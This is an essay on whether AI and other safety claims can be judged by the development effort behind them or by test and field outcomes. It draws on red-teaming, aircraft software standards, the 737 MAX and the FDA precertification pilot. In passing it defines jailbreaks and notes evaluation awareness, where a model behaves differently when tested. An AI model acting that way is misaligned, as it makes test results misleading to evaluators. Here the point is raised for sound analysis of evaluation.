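# Judging AI safety by development effort versus demonstrated outcomes

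## Two kinds of evidence that a system is safe

Regulators, customers and outside researchers have to decide how far to believe AI developers' claims about the safety of their systems. Aviation, medicine and the chemical industry faced the same problem long before AI did. In all of these fields, people still disagree about whether to judge a product by the care that went into making it or by how it behaves.

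Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent. It could support this claim by reporting that forty testers spent six weeks trying to get such help from the model, that staff followed a written safety procedure throughout, and that an outside auditor found the procedure in order. Or it could report that the model refused all 1,000 requests in a test written by outsiders, and that six months of monitoring found no user who got such help. The first report describes what the company did, and someone could know all of it without knowing what the chatbot does when a user asks about nerve agents.

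Process evidence describes what the developer did, such as procedures followed, hours spent, staff assigned or audits passed. Outcome evidence describes how the system behaves, and it includes test results and field records. Test results measure behavior under conditions that an evaluator set up, while field records document the behavior and harm that people observe in real use. An evaluator can run tests before release and use them to look for failures that nobody wants to wait to see in real use. Field records cover real users, including malicious ones, but they only start to accumulate after release.

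Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can produce both kinds of evidence. Six weeks of red-teaming is process evidence, and what the testers found is outcome evidence. A company that reports only the time spent leaves out the more useful evidence. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks and fixes what the testers find.

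With chatbots, red-teamers mostly attack safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around it. One safeguard placed around the model is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

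Developers can gather all their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), the format came from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The paper says the argument must conclude that the risk is acceptable, so showing that the developer tested the system with the best available techniques is not enough. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for a current model, acceptable risk means less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Developers can still include evidence about their process, but they have to explain why it bears on the risk, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades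 them otherwise. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

### Why effort can be evidence, and when it stops

Effort can be evidence of safety because it makes the system safer. If a tester finds a jailbreak and an engineer fixes it, the released model is safer than it would have been. Effort can also be evidence when it doesn't change the system. A developer who invites a hostile auditor probably expects to do well, while a careless developer would rather avoid the audit, so inviting one distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

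Effort stops separating careful developers from careless ones when a careless developer can easily produce the same evidence. If a safety policy takes a lawyer a week to write, every company will have one, so having one is weak evidence of care. The separation also disappears once effort becomes the target, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If approval depends on hours of red-teaming, a company can add hours by hiring beginners or having the same testers rerun last year's attacks. Effort that makes a system safer remains somewhat better evidence, because a company that fixes its jailbreaks only to please a regulator has still fixed them. But the company has to do the work properly, and outsiders have trouble seeing whether it did.

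Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when it is enough for a regulator to check effort. They considered firms legally required to write safety plans. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan has a net payoff to the firm, *M*, which the firm learns only by planning. Before that, it has an expectation, E(*M*). Without regulation, the firm plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be greater than zero.

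If planning looks like a waste of money to a firm but *M* would turn out positive, the regulator only has to make the firm plan. Coglianese and Lazer think it may be enough to check how much money and effort the firm put into planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on this theory. It requires firms to plan how to use less of these chemicals, but not to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

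If *M* is negative, effort is a much worse guide. The firm loses money by acting on its plan, so it has a reason to file the plan without acting on it, or to leave out hazards that would be expensive to fix. Ordering firms to carry out their plans can even reduce planning. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to it, and a 10% chance of finding one that the regulator would require and that would cost the firm $2 million. The expected payoff from looking is minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not looking. They suspect that the most common situation is one in which a firm has too little reason either to plan or to act.

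Their example of that situation is food safety, where the two kinds of evidence conflicted. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyze their hazards, set limits at the points where they could control them, and keep records. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001. It found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. This process evidence suggested that the program was doing badly. Yet Salmonella in the meat that the department sampled had fallen by roughly 10 to 60% from the baseline, depending on the product. There was no control group, so something other than the plans may have caused the drop, and the 47 plants were less than 1% of the total. Still, a reader who had seen only the violations would probably have guessed that Salmonella had risen.

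Few AI developers seem to check whether their documented controls match real-world outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations that report on how they manage AI risk, and few of them did this systematically.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. In its odds form it reads:

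posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a system is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is safe divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is unsafe. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

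Suppose that 95% of developers with safe systems complete a certain checklist, and so do 90% of developers with unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought a system had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 51% after learning that its developer completed the checklist. Now suppose that 90% of safe systems pass a hidden test and only 20% of unsafe ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so learning that the system passed should raise the same 50% to 82%.

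| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist complete | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Checklist incomplete | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Hidden test passed | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Hidden test failed | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

It would take about 28 completed checklists to match one pass on the hidden test, even if the checklists were independent and their ratios could be multiplied. They would not be independent, because a firm that completes one checklist tends to complete the rest. An incomplete checklist is stronger evidence than a complete one, since it halves the odds that the system is safe. That is a decent reason to require checklists, even though a complete one is only weak evidence of safety.

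Under the formula, evidence of effort can be stronger than evidence of outcomes. An audit that 80% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would pass has a ratio of 8, compared with 4.5 for the hidden test, assuming the careful developers are the ones with safe systems. The test's ratio also depends on keeping the questions secret. If developers can see the questions and train for them, so that 80% of unsafe systems pass, the ratio drops to about 1.1, roughly the same as the checklist's.

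These percentages are made up, and real ones are hard to get. The ratio depends on how often an unsafe system would have passed, and measuring that requires an unsafe system to test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the resulting pass rate. Without it, nobody can tell how much evidence of safety a clean red-teaming result provides.

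### What a record with no failures proves

Often the outcome evidence is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three says how high the failure rate could still be. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

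(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

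The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. Calculating the probability that the rate is below 0.3% requires a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors need special care when the failure count is zero, because different priors that are all presented as neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior. That can legitimately include process evidence, since what the developer did is part of what a reviewer knows before the first trial.

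Whether an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is reassuring depends on how many queries the system receives. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. A chatbot that receives a million requests of the relevant kind could fail on 3,000 of them, which would still be consistent with its 1,000 clean trials. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million clean trials.

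Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of giving none on the test, while a model that does so for 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance. A result with no harmful answers is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

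This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials in AI tests often aren't independent, because the test writers generate prompts from templates. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and the model's answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves about 294 effective trials and raises the bound from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur calls using the effective number of trials in this way a first-order heuristic, but more careful methods also raise the bound.

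A test that doesn't resemble real use is harder to fix, because running more trials doesn't help. If failures cluster in a kind of request that the test hardly covers, a result of no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from ordinary chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. Attackers may well write prompts that are more like the test's, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle the question. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. In that case, trials with no failures limit only the failure rate during testing.

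A system's field record comes from conditions more like those it will face in future use, at least until the users or the product change. However, failures that nobody notices are recorded as successes.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

A regulator can prescribe the means a firm uses, require a management process, or require a result. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish these by whether the regulator steps in while the firm is acting, while it is planning, or when its output appears. The examples in the table come from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

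| Type of rule | Example | Evidence that a firm complied | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed means ("technology-based") | Install a particular type of valve | Process | Firms are alike and their technology is stable |
| Required management process ("management-based") | Establish and carry out a safety management program | Process | Firms differ and results are hard to measure |
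| Required result ("performance-based") | Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a limit | Outcome | The regulator can measure results cheaply |

Coglianese and Lazer generally prefer that regulators require a result when they can measure it, because firms can then look for the cheapest way to achieve it. An emissions limit works because someone can put a meter on the chimney. A regulator that prescribes the means instead doesn't have to measure the result, but a rule that suits one plant may be useless or wasteful at another, and firms have no reason to invent anything better. Certification levels for aircraft code, which set how much checking a developer has to show, also rely on process evidence.

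Management rules do not require firms to demonstrate a lower risk of major accidents, and The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that demonstrating this would be especially difficult when the accidents are complex and rare. The rule of three shows why. If each year counts as one trial, twenty years without an explosion at a chemical plant is still compatible with a yearly risk of more than one in ten.

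The National Academies later expanded the three types to four, sorting rules by whether they require means or ends and whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The added type requires a firm to avoid the harm and penalizes it if the harm occurs. The scheme places safety-case rules under required management processes. Buhl and her co-authors insist that a safety case be about outcomes, and both views can be right, because the law requires the developer to produce an argument and the argument has to be about how the system behaves. A regulator who can only confirm that the document exists has only process evidence.

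Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based rules suit AI. AI systems are too varied and change too fast for anyone to prescribe their design, they argue, and the outputs of concern are often too numerous or too hard to define for a regulator to limit. They list red-teaming, audits, staff training and documentation among the management practices that a law could require, but warn that good results from such laws are "never guaranteed".

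Coglianese and Lazer had explained why two decades earlier. The conditions that lead a regulator to choose management rules also make it hard to tell good management from bad, and firms with no motive of their own to manage well may "go through the motions or game the system". The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulated seafood with hazard-planning rules like those for meat, could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the inspectors had picked was not running, so they read the paperwork instead.

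## Aircraft software: approval by how the code was developed

Airliners rely on software to hold their altitude, move fuel between tanks and control the engines. Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator has to accept this software as safe, mostly on evidence of how it was developed. Most developers follow the DO-178C standard, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts following the standard as one way to comply with the law. A developer may propose another way if it ensures an equivalent level of safety.

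Much of the evidence about the standard concerns its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. That evidence should apply fairly well to the current version. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) reports that the committee that revised DO-178B set out to improve it "without raising the bar".

### Levels, objectives and test coverage

Safety engineers first ask what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working, worked wrongly or did something unintended. The worst outcome that a piece of software could cause determines its level, from A to E. The developer must meet every objective listed for that level. The tolerable failure rates and the DO-178B counts below come from Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, and the DO-178C counts from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

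| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
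| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping. They specify what the developer has to achieve but leave the method open. Several require the developer to trace each need through to the code and tests. For example, if the aircraft needs a fuel system that keeps the wings balanced, the developer has to link that need to a detailed software requirement, the requirement to particular lines of code, and the code to tests. An auditor can then find the code that carries out any requirement and the reason for any line of code. For some objectives, someone independent of the development team has to check the work, and the higher levels require independent checks for more objectives.

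The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose the software should deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the pilot has pulled a lever (*A*) and there is weight on the left wheels (*B*) or the right wheels (*C*). The code contains the decision *A and (B or C)*.

At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the code, and a single test in which the reversers deploy would be enough for this decision. At level B, the decision also has to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each input can change the result on its own while the others stay the same. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out the criterion for practitioners. Four tests are enough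 in this example:

| Test | Lever pulled (*A*) | Weight on left (*B*) | Weight on right (*C*) | Reversers should deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but over a million for a decision with 20 inputs. MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests for a decision that size.

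Suppose the programmer reads the right-wheel sensor backwards, so the code treats "no weight" as "weight". Tests 1 and 2, which would satisfy level B, both pass. Test 3 exposes the mistake, because the reversers deploy with no weight on either side. But tests that satisfy MC/DC can still miss mistakes. If the programmer misplaces a bracket and writes *(A and B) or C*, all four tests pass, and they also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. This code would deploy the reversers whenever there was weight on the right wheels, including during takeoff. A different set of four tests that also satisfies MC/DC would have caught the mistake.

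Rushby thinks that the MC/DC objective has uses beyond thorough testing. Developers have to write the tests from the requirements, but they measure coverage on the code. They can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the objective forces them to write detailed requirements. It also reveals code that tests written from the requirements cannot reach, which might do something unexpected in flight. A developer who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing, since the standard does not state the purpose of most objectives.

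Checking all this takes a lot of work, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of it to manufacturers' employees whom it approves. Rushby acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest. The arguments for the arrangement are that insiders know their systems better than visiting inspectors would, and that there are more insiders than inspectors. If the FAA chooses not to take part in its usual exchanges with a developer, the agency's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets the developer count the objectives for those exchanges as met once it has produced the required documents.

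EASA also considers a developer's history. It lets companies keep using their old DO-178B processes for new software if they have already used them on certified software of the same level or higher, and if there are no known deficiencies that would leave an objective unmet.

### Why testing the finished software is not enough

The figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours comes from a rough calculation that Rushby reconstructs. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures to prevent. For none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur only about once per billion hours. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, so the calculation is out of date, but regulators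 have kept the number.

Showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, by the rule of three. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the ways around this problem and found that none worked. It used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight. At that rate, a tester with one unit would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and tests of such expensive systems rarely used more than 10 units.

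Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If software handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could finish testing in about 16 months. But flight control software handles 10 or more inputs a second and uses most of the computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up the tests.

Another way around the problem is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of running to appear, coincidentally the same figure as before.

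Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. Three teams could write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft could act on the majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

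Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Those programs were fairly unreliable, and testers could not check whether highly reliable versions do better. If two versions failed together only once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably miss it, yet that rate would be a hundred times higher than the target allows. Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unappealing. Regulators could accept a much higher failure rate or stop expecting experiments to show that software meets the target.

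Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. Suppose that an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under one common way of representing such ignorance, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

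So after 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the assessor would first need 99,000 clean hours. An assessor who begins with good reasons for confidence needs less testing, so Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including good engineering practice and experience with similar products. They concluded that combining these with test results would raise the reliability an assessor could demonstrate, but not to the level the most critical software needs.

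In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are more optimistic than earlier work about combining the two kinds of evidence. If an assessor has studied how developers built a system and is 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Without that confidence, there would be only even odds of another *n*. The assessor also doesn't need to justify the whole life of the fleet at once. If a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to begin, which ten units could complete in six weeks. The first year's field record then helps to justify the second year, when more aircraft are flying.

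One objection is that this exposes the first passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the estimated risk is higher at first but argue that the prior confidence keeps it tolerable from the start. A more serious problem is that the argument depends on the 95% confidence, which comes from process evidence. They don't think anyone can currently justify such a number for machine learning, because a model learns its behavior from examples and developers cannot explain its inner workings in enough detail. They recommend surrounding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can check with conventional methods.

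Rushby's earlier paper offers a way to think about what process evidence contributes. Software that is perfect, in the sense that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran, has no failure rate to estimate. So, for a randomly chosen use of the software:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear plants assume that protection software is imperfect, so they set the first term to 1 and require heavy testing to show that the second is below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators instead set the second term to 1 and rely on the development process as evidence that the first is tiny. Moving from level B to level A in DO-178C adds two objectives and some independent checking, while the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold. The standard contains no explanation of how the extra work produces the lower rate.

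Rushby doubts that it does. He guessed from the incidents on record in 2011 that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although DO-178B gave them no credit for it. This testing may put the second term below 1 in 1,000. Dividing the failure rate by 1 in 1,000 suggests that level A work leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby calls this estimate rough, but it is far higher than one in a billion.

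### Whether the required work leads to fewer faults

The most direct comparison of the levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft that Britain bought in the 1990s. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted more evidence about its software, so analysts used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) describes lessons from this kind of work on military aircraft. German published a version of the article in the defense software journal CrossTalk in 2003.

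German reported no significant difference between level A and level B code in the rate of anomalies, the analysts' term for anything that looked wrong. The main extra requirement at level A was MC/DC testing, so the result suggested that some of the most expensive work in the standard achieved very little. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. He also reported surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, although tracing and coverage are supposed to reveal it.

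Dewi Daniels, who had led one of the analysis teams, thinks this conclusion is unfounded. In the mailing-list exchange *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), he recalled that the schedule was so tight that his team had to analyze the code before anyone had tested it. When another engineer asked whether this applied to all of the code, Daniels replied that some of it might have been through the full DO-178B verification process, but most had not.

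If Daniels is right, we can learn almost nothing about MC/DC from the comparison. Level A code that has not yet had its extra testing should look much like level B code, whether or not the testing works. Daniels was recalling the work about two decades later, and he could not rule out that some of the code had been fully tested. But he worked on the analysis himself, and the CrossTalk article does not say which programs had been tested when the analysts received them. The finding is too weak to use as evidence against the standard, and it does not support the standard either.

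German's figures differ much more by programming language. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Programs in SPARK, a restricted language designed so that software tools can prove things about the code, averaged 4. Daniels had analyzed the worst program and remembered that its design did not match its requirements and its code did not match its design, so the language was probably not the only cause. A team that chooses SPARK is also likely to be careful in other ways. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so the anomaly count is a rough guide to danger.

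Outside aviation, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 software products from one large company. They rated the process behind each product on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale running from improvised work to work that a company measures and continually improves. Products from more mature processes had fewer defects for their size. A 1% increase in maturity was associated with an increase of about 1.6% in quality. The mature processes required extra effort, but they saved more effort than they added by reducing rework.

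This is evidence that process can predict outcomes, though a 1% increase is hard to interpret on a five-step scale. The study was also observational and covered one company, so better tools or more experienced staff could account for some of the improvement. It counted ordinary defects, which are common enough to compare across 30 products, but catastrophic failures are too rare to study this way.

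Evidence on coverage is less favorable. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They introduced artificial faults through small changes to the programs and counted how many each set of tests caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage, including one related to MC/DC, predicted the number of faults caught no better than simple ones.

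Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that the tests neglect, and advise against making it a target. DO-178C uses coverage in both ways. A developer writes tests from the requirements and then looks for code that they missed, but level A approval also depends on reaching full coverage. A developer in a hurry could write tests just to fill the gaps. The standard's rule that every test must come from a requirement is meant to prevent this. The study could not measure whether that rule helps, because it drew its test sets at random from the programs' existing tests.

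The best evidence for the standard is probably aviation's safety record. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Pilots who lost track of their position used to fly working aircraft into the ground, and these accidents caused half of all aviation deaths until a software-based warning system largely eliminated them.

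Rushby is cautious about crediting this record to DO-178B. Investigators study every accident and incident, and what they learn goes into later rules. Airliners are similar and change slowly, so a single standard suits them all. Most of the companies have long experience and take safety seriously, so they may do more than the standard requires. In 2011, Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without that tradition and supervising them less closely. He also found some of the flaws behind recent incidents so bad that he wondered how the software had met the standard. He thinks nobody knows exactly how well the approach works, or why.

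A National Academies committee had recommended a different emphasis in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*. It wanted developers to state exactly which properties their software has and under what conditions, and to support those claims with evidence that an outsider could examine. The committee thought neither a good process nor extensive testing was enough. It valued process largely because disciplined records let a reviewer connect the evidence to the finished software.

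Rushby agrees that the argument should be explicit. He suggests that a standard like DO-178C contains an implicit safety case, because the people who wrote it must have had reasons for choosing each objective but didn't record them. If those reasons don't apply to a new kind of system, the developer can meet every objective and neither the developer nor the regulator will notice the problem. But writing the argument down doesn't guarantee that it is sound. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case had been worthless. A standard at least draws on the experience of many people, while a company may write its safety case alone.

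### The Boeing 737 MAX: correct code for a wrong requirement

In the incidents Rushby reviewed, essentially all of the software failures came from faulty requirements, and none came from programming errors. DO-178B seemed to be good at making code match its requirements, which is the aim of most of its objectives. Engineers decide what the aircraft needs in a separate process before the standard applies, and mistakes made there pass into the software.

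The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Put simply, MCAS was required to do this when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle-of-attack reading was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

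In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 MCAS acted on another false reading and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software had met Boeing's requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby class the crashes as system failures, in which parts that each meet their requirements can still combine to cause a disaster.

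More work under DO-178C would probably not have helped. MC/DC for the simplified decision takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. MCAS would have passed all four, and none of them distinguishes a high angle of attack from a false reading of one, because the requirement didn't either. Tracing would have linked the code to the requirement, and an independent reviewer would have found that they matched.

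The mistake was in the safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. The regulations don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

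Boeing tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator and got a good result. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, found that engineers had moved the stabilizer without simulating the bad sensor that caused the activation. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once, which made the emergency harder than the one Boeing had tested.

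Outcome evidence revealed the mistake, but the FAA was slow to act on it. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left the software as it was. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping the stabilizer and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash and kept it grounded until November 2020. The fix changed the requirements for MCAS, which now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.

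## The FDA's attempt to approve software developers instead of devices

Aviation regulators look at how a company developed each piece of software. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot to explore going further and appraising a software company as a whole. A company that did well would be precertified, and its medical software could then reach patients with less review than usual, or with none. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 without precertifying any company, and concluded that it would need a new law to run such a program.

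### Rules for the manufacturer and review of the device

The ordinary US system uses both process and outcome evidence. Quality-system rules govern the manufacturer, including how it controls its designs, chooses suppliers and handles complaints. The current version took effect on February 2, 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). FDA inspectors check whether manufacturers comply.

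Premarket review examines the device. In 1976 Congress divided devices into three classes. General controls, which include the quality-system rules, are the basic requirements for devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding kind of review.

The maker of a class II device usually files a 510(k), in which it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device has no equivalent, so it falls into class III automatically. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request to have the FDA put the device in class I or II instead. When the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and competitors can then file 510(k)s for devices of that type.

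In its working model for the pilot, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA argued that this system suits hardware better than software. Hardware makers change their products every few months or years, while software developers change theirs every few weeks or months. Submissions also describe practices a company uses for all its products, so reviewers may read about the same practices each time it files.

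### How precertification would have worked

The FDA launched the pilot in July 2017. It chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Tidepool and Verily. The pilot covered software that serves a medical purpose on its own, such as a diagnostic app, but not software built into a hardware device.

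Under the working model, a company would first undergo an "excellence appraisal" lasting two to five days. FDA staff, or later an accredited third party, would judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether it proactively looked for problems. The company would choose which part of its business to have appraised and which activities and performance indicators to present as evidence of its excellence. The FDA did not intend the appraisal to be an audit.

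One indicator in the working model is the number of bugs that return because a company lost track of changes to its code. A rise would suggest a problem with how the company releases updates. Other examples have less to do with safety. To show that it learns from real-world data, a company could report how quickly it gets changes to market and how users feel about new features. The working model links both measures to the business goal of getting more people to use the software.

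A company with a limited track record could earn level 1 precertification, even if it had never sold a medical device. Level 2 required a proven record of delivering and maintaining products.

The company would then work out whether its new product needed premarket review. This depended on its level and on the product's risk category, which came from an international scheme running from I (lowest risk) to IV:

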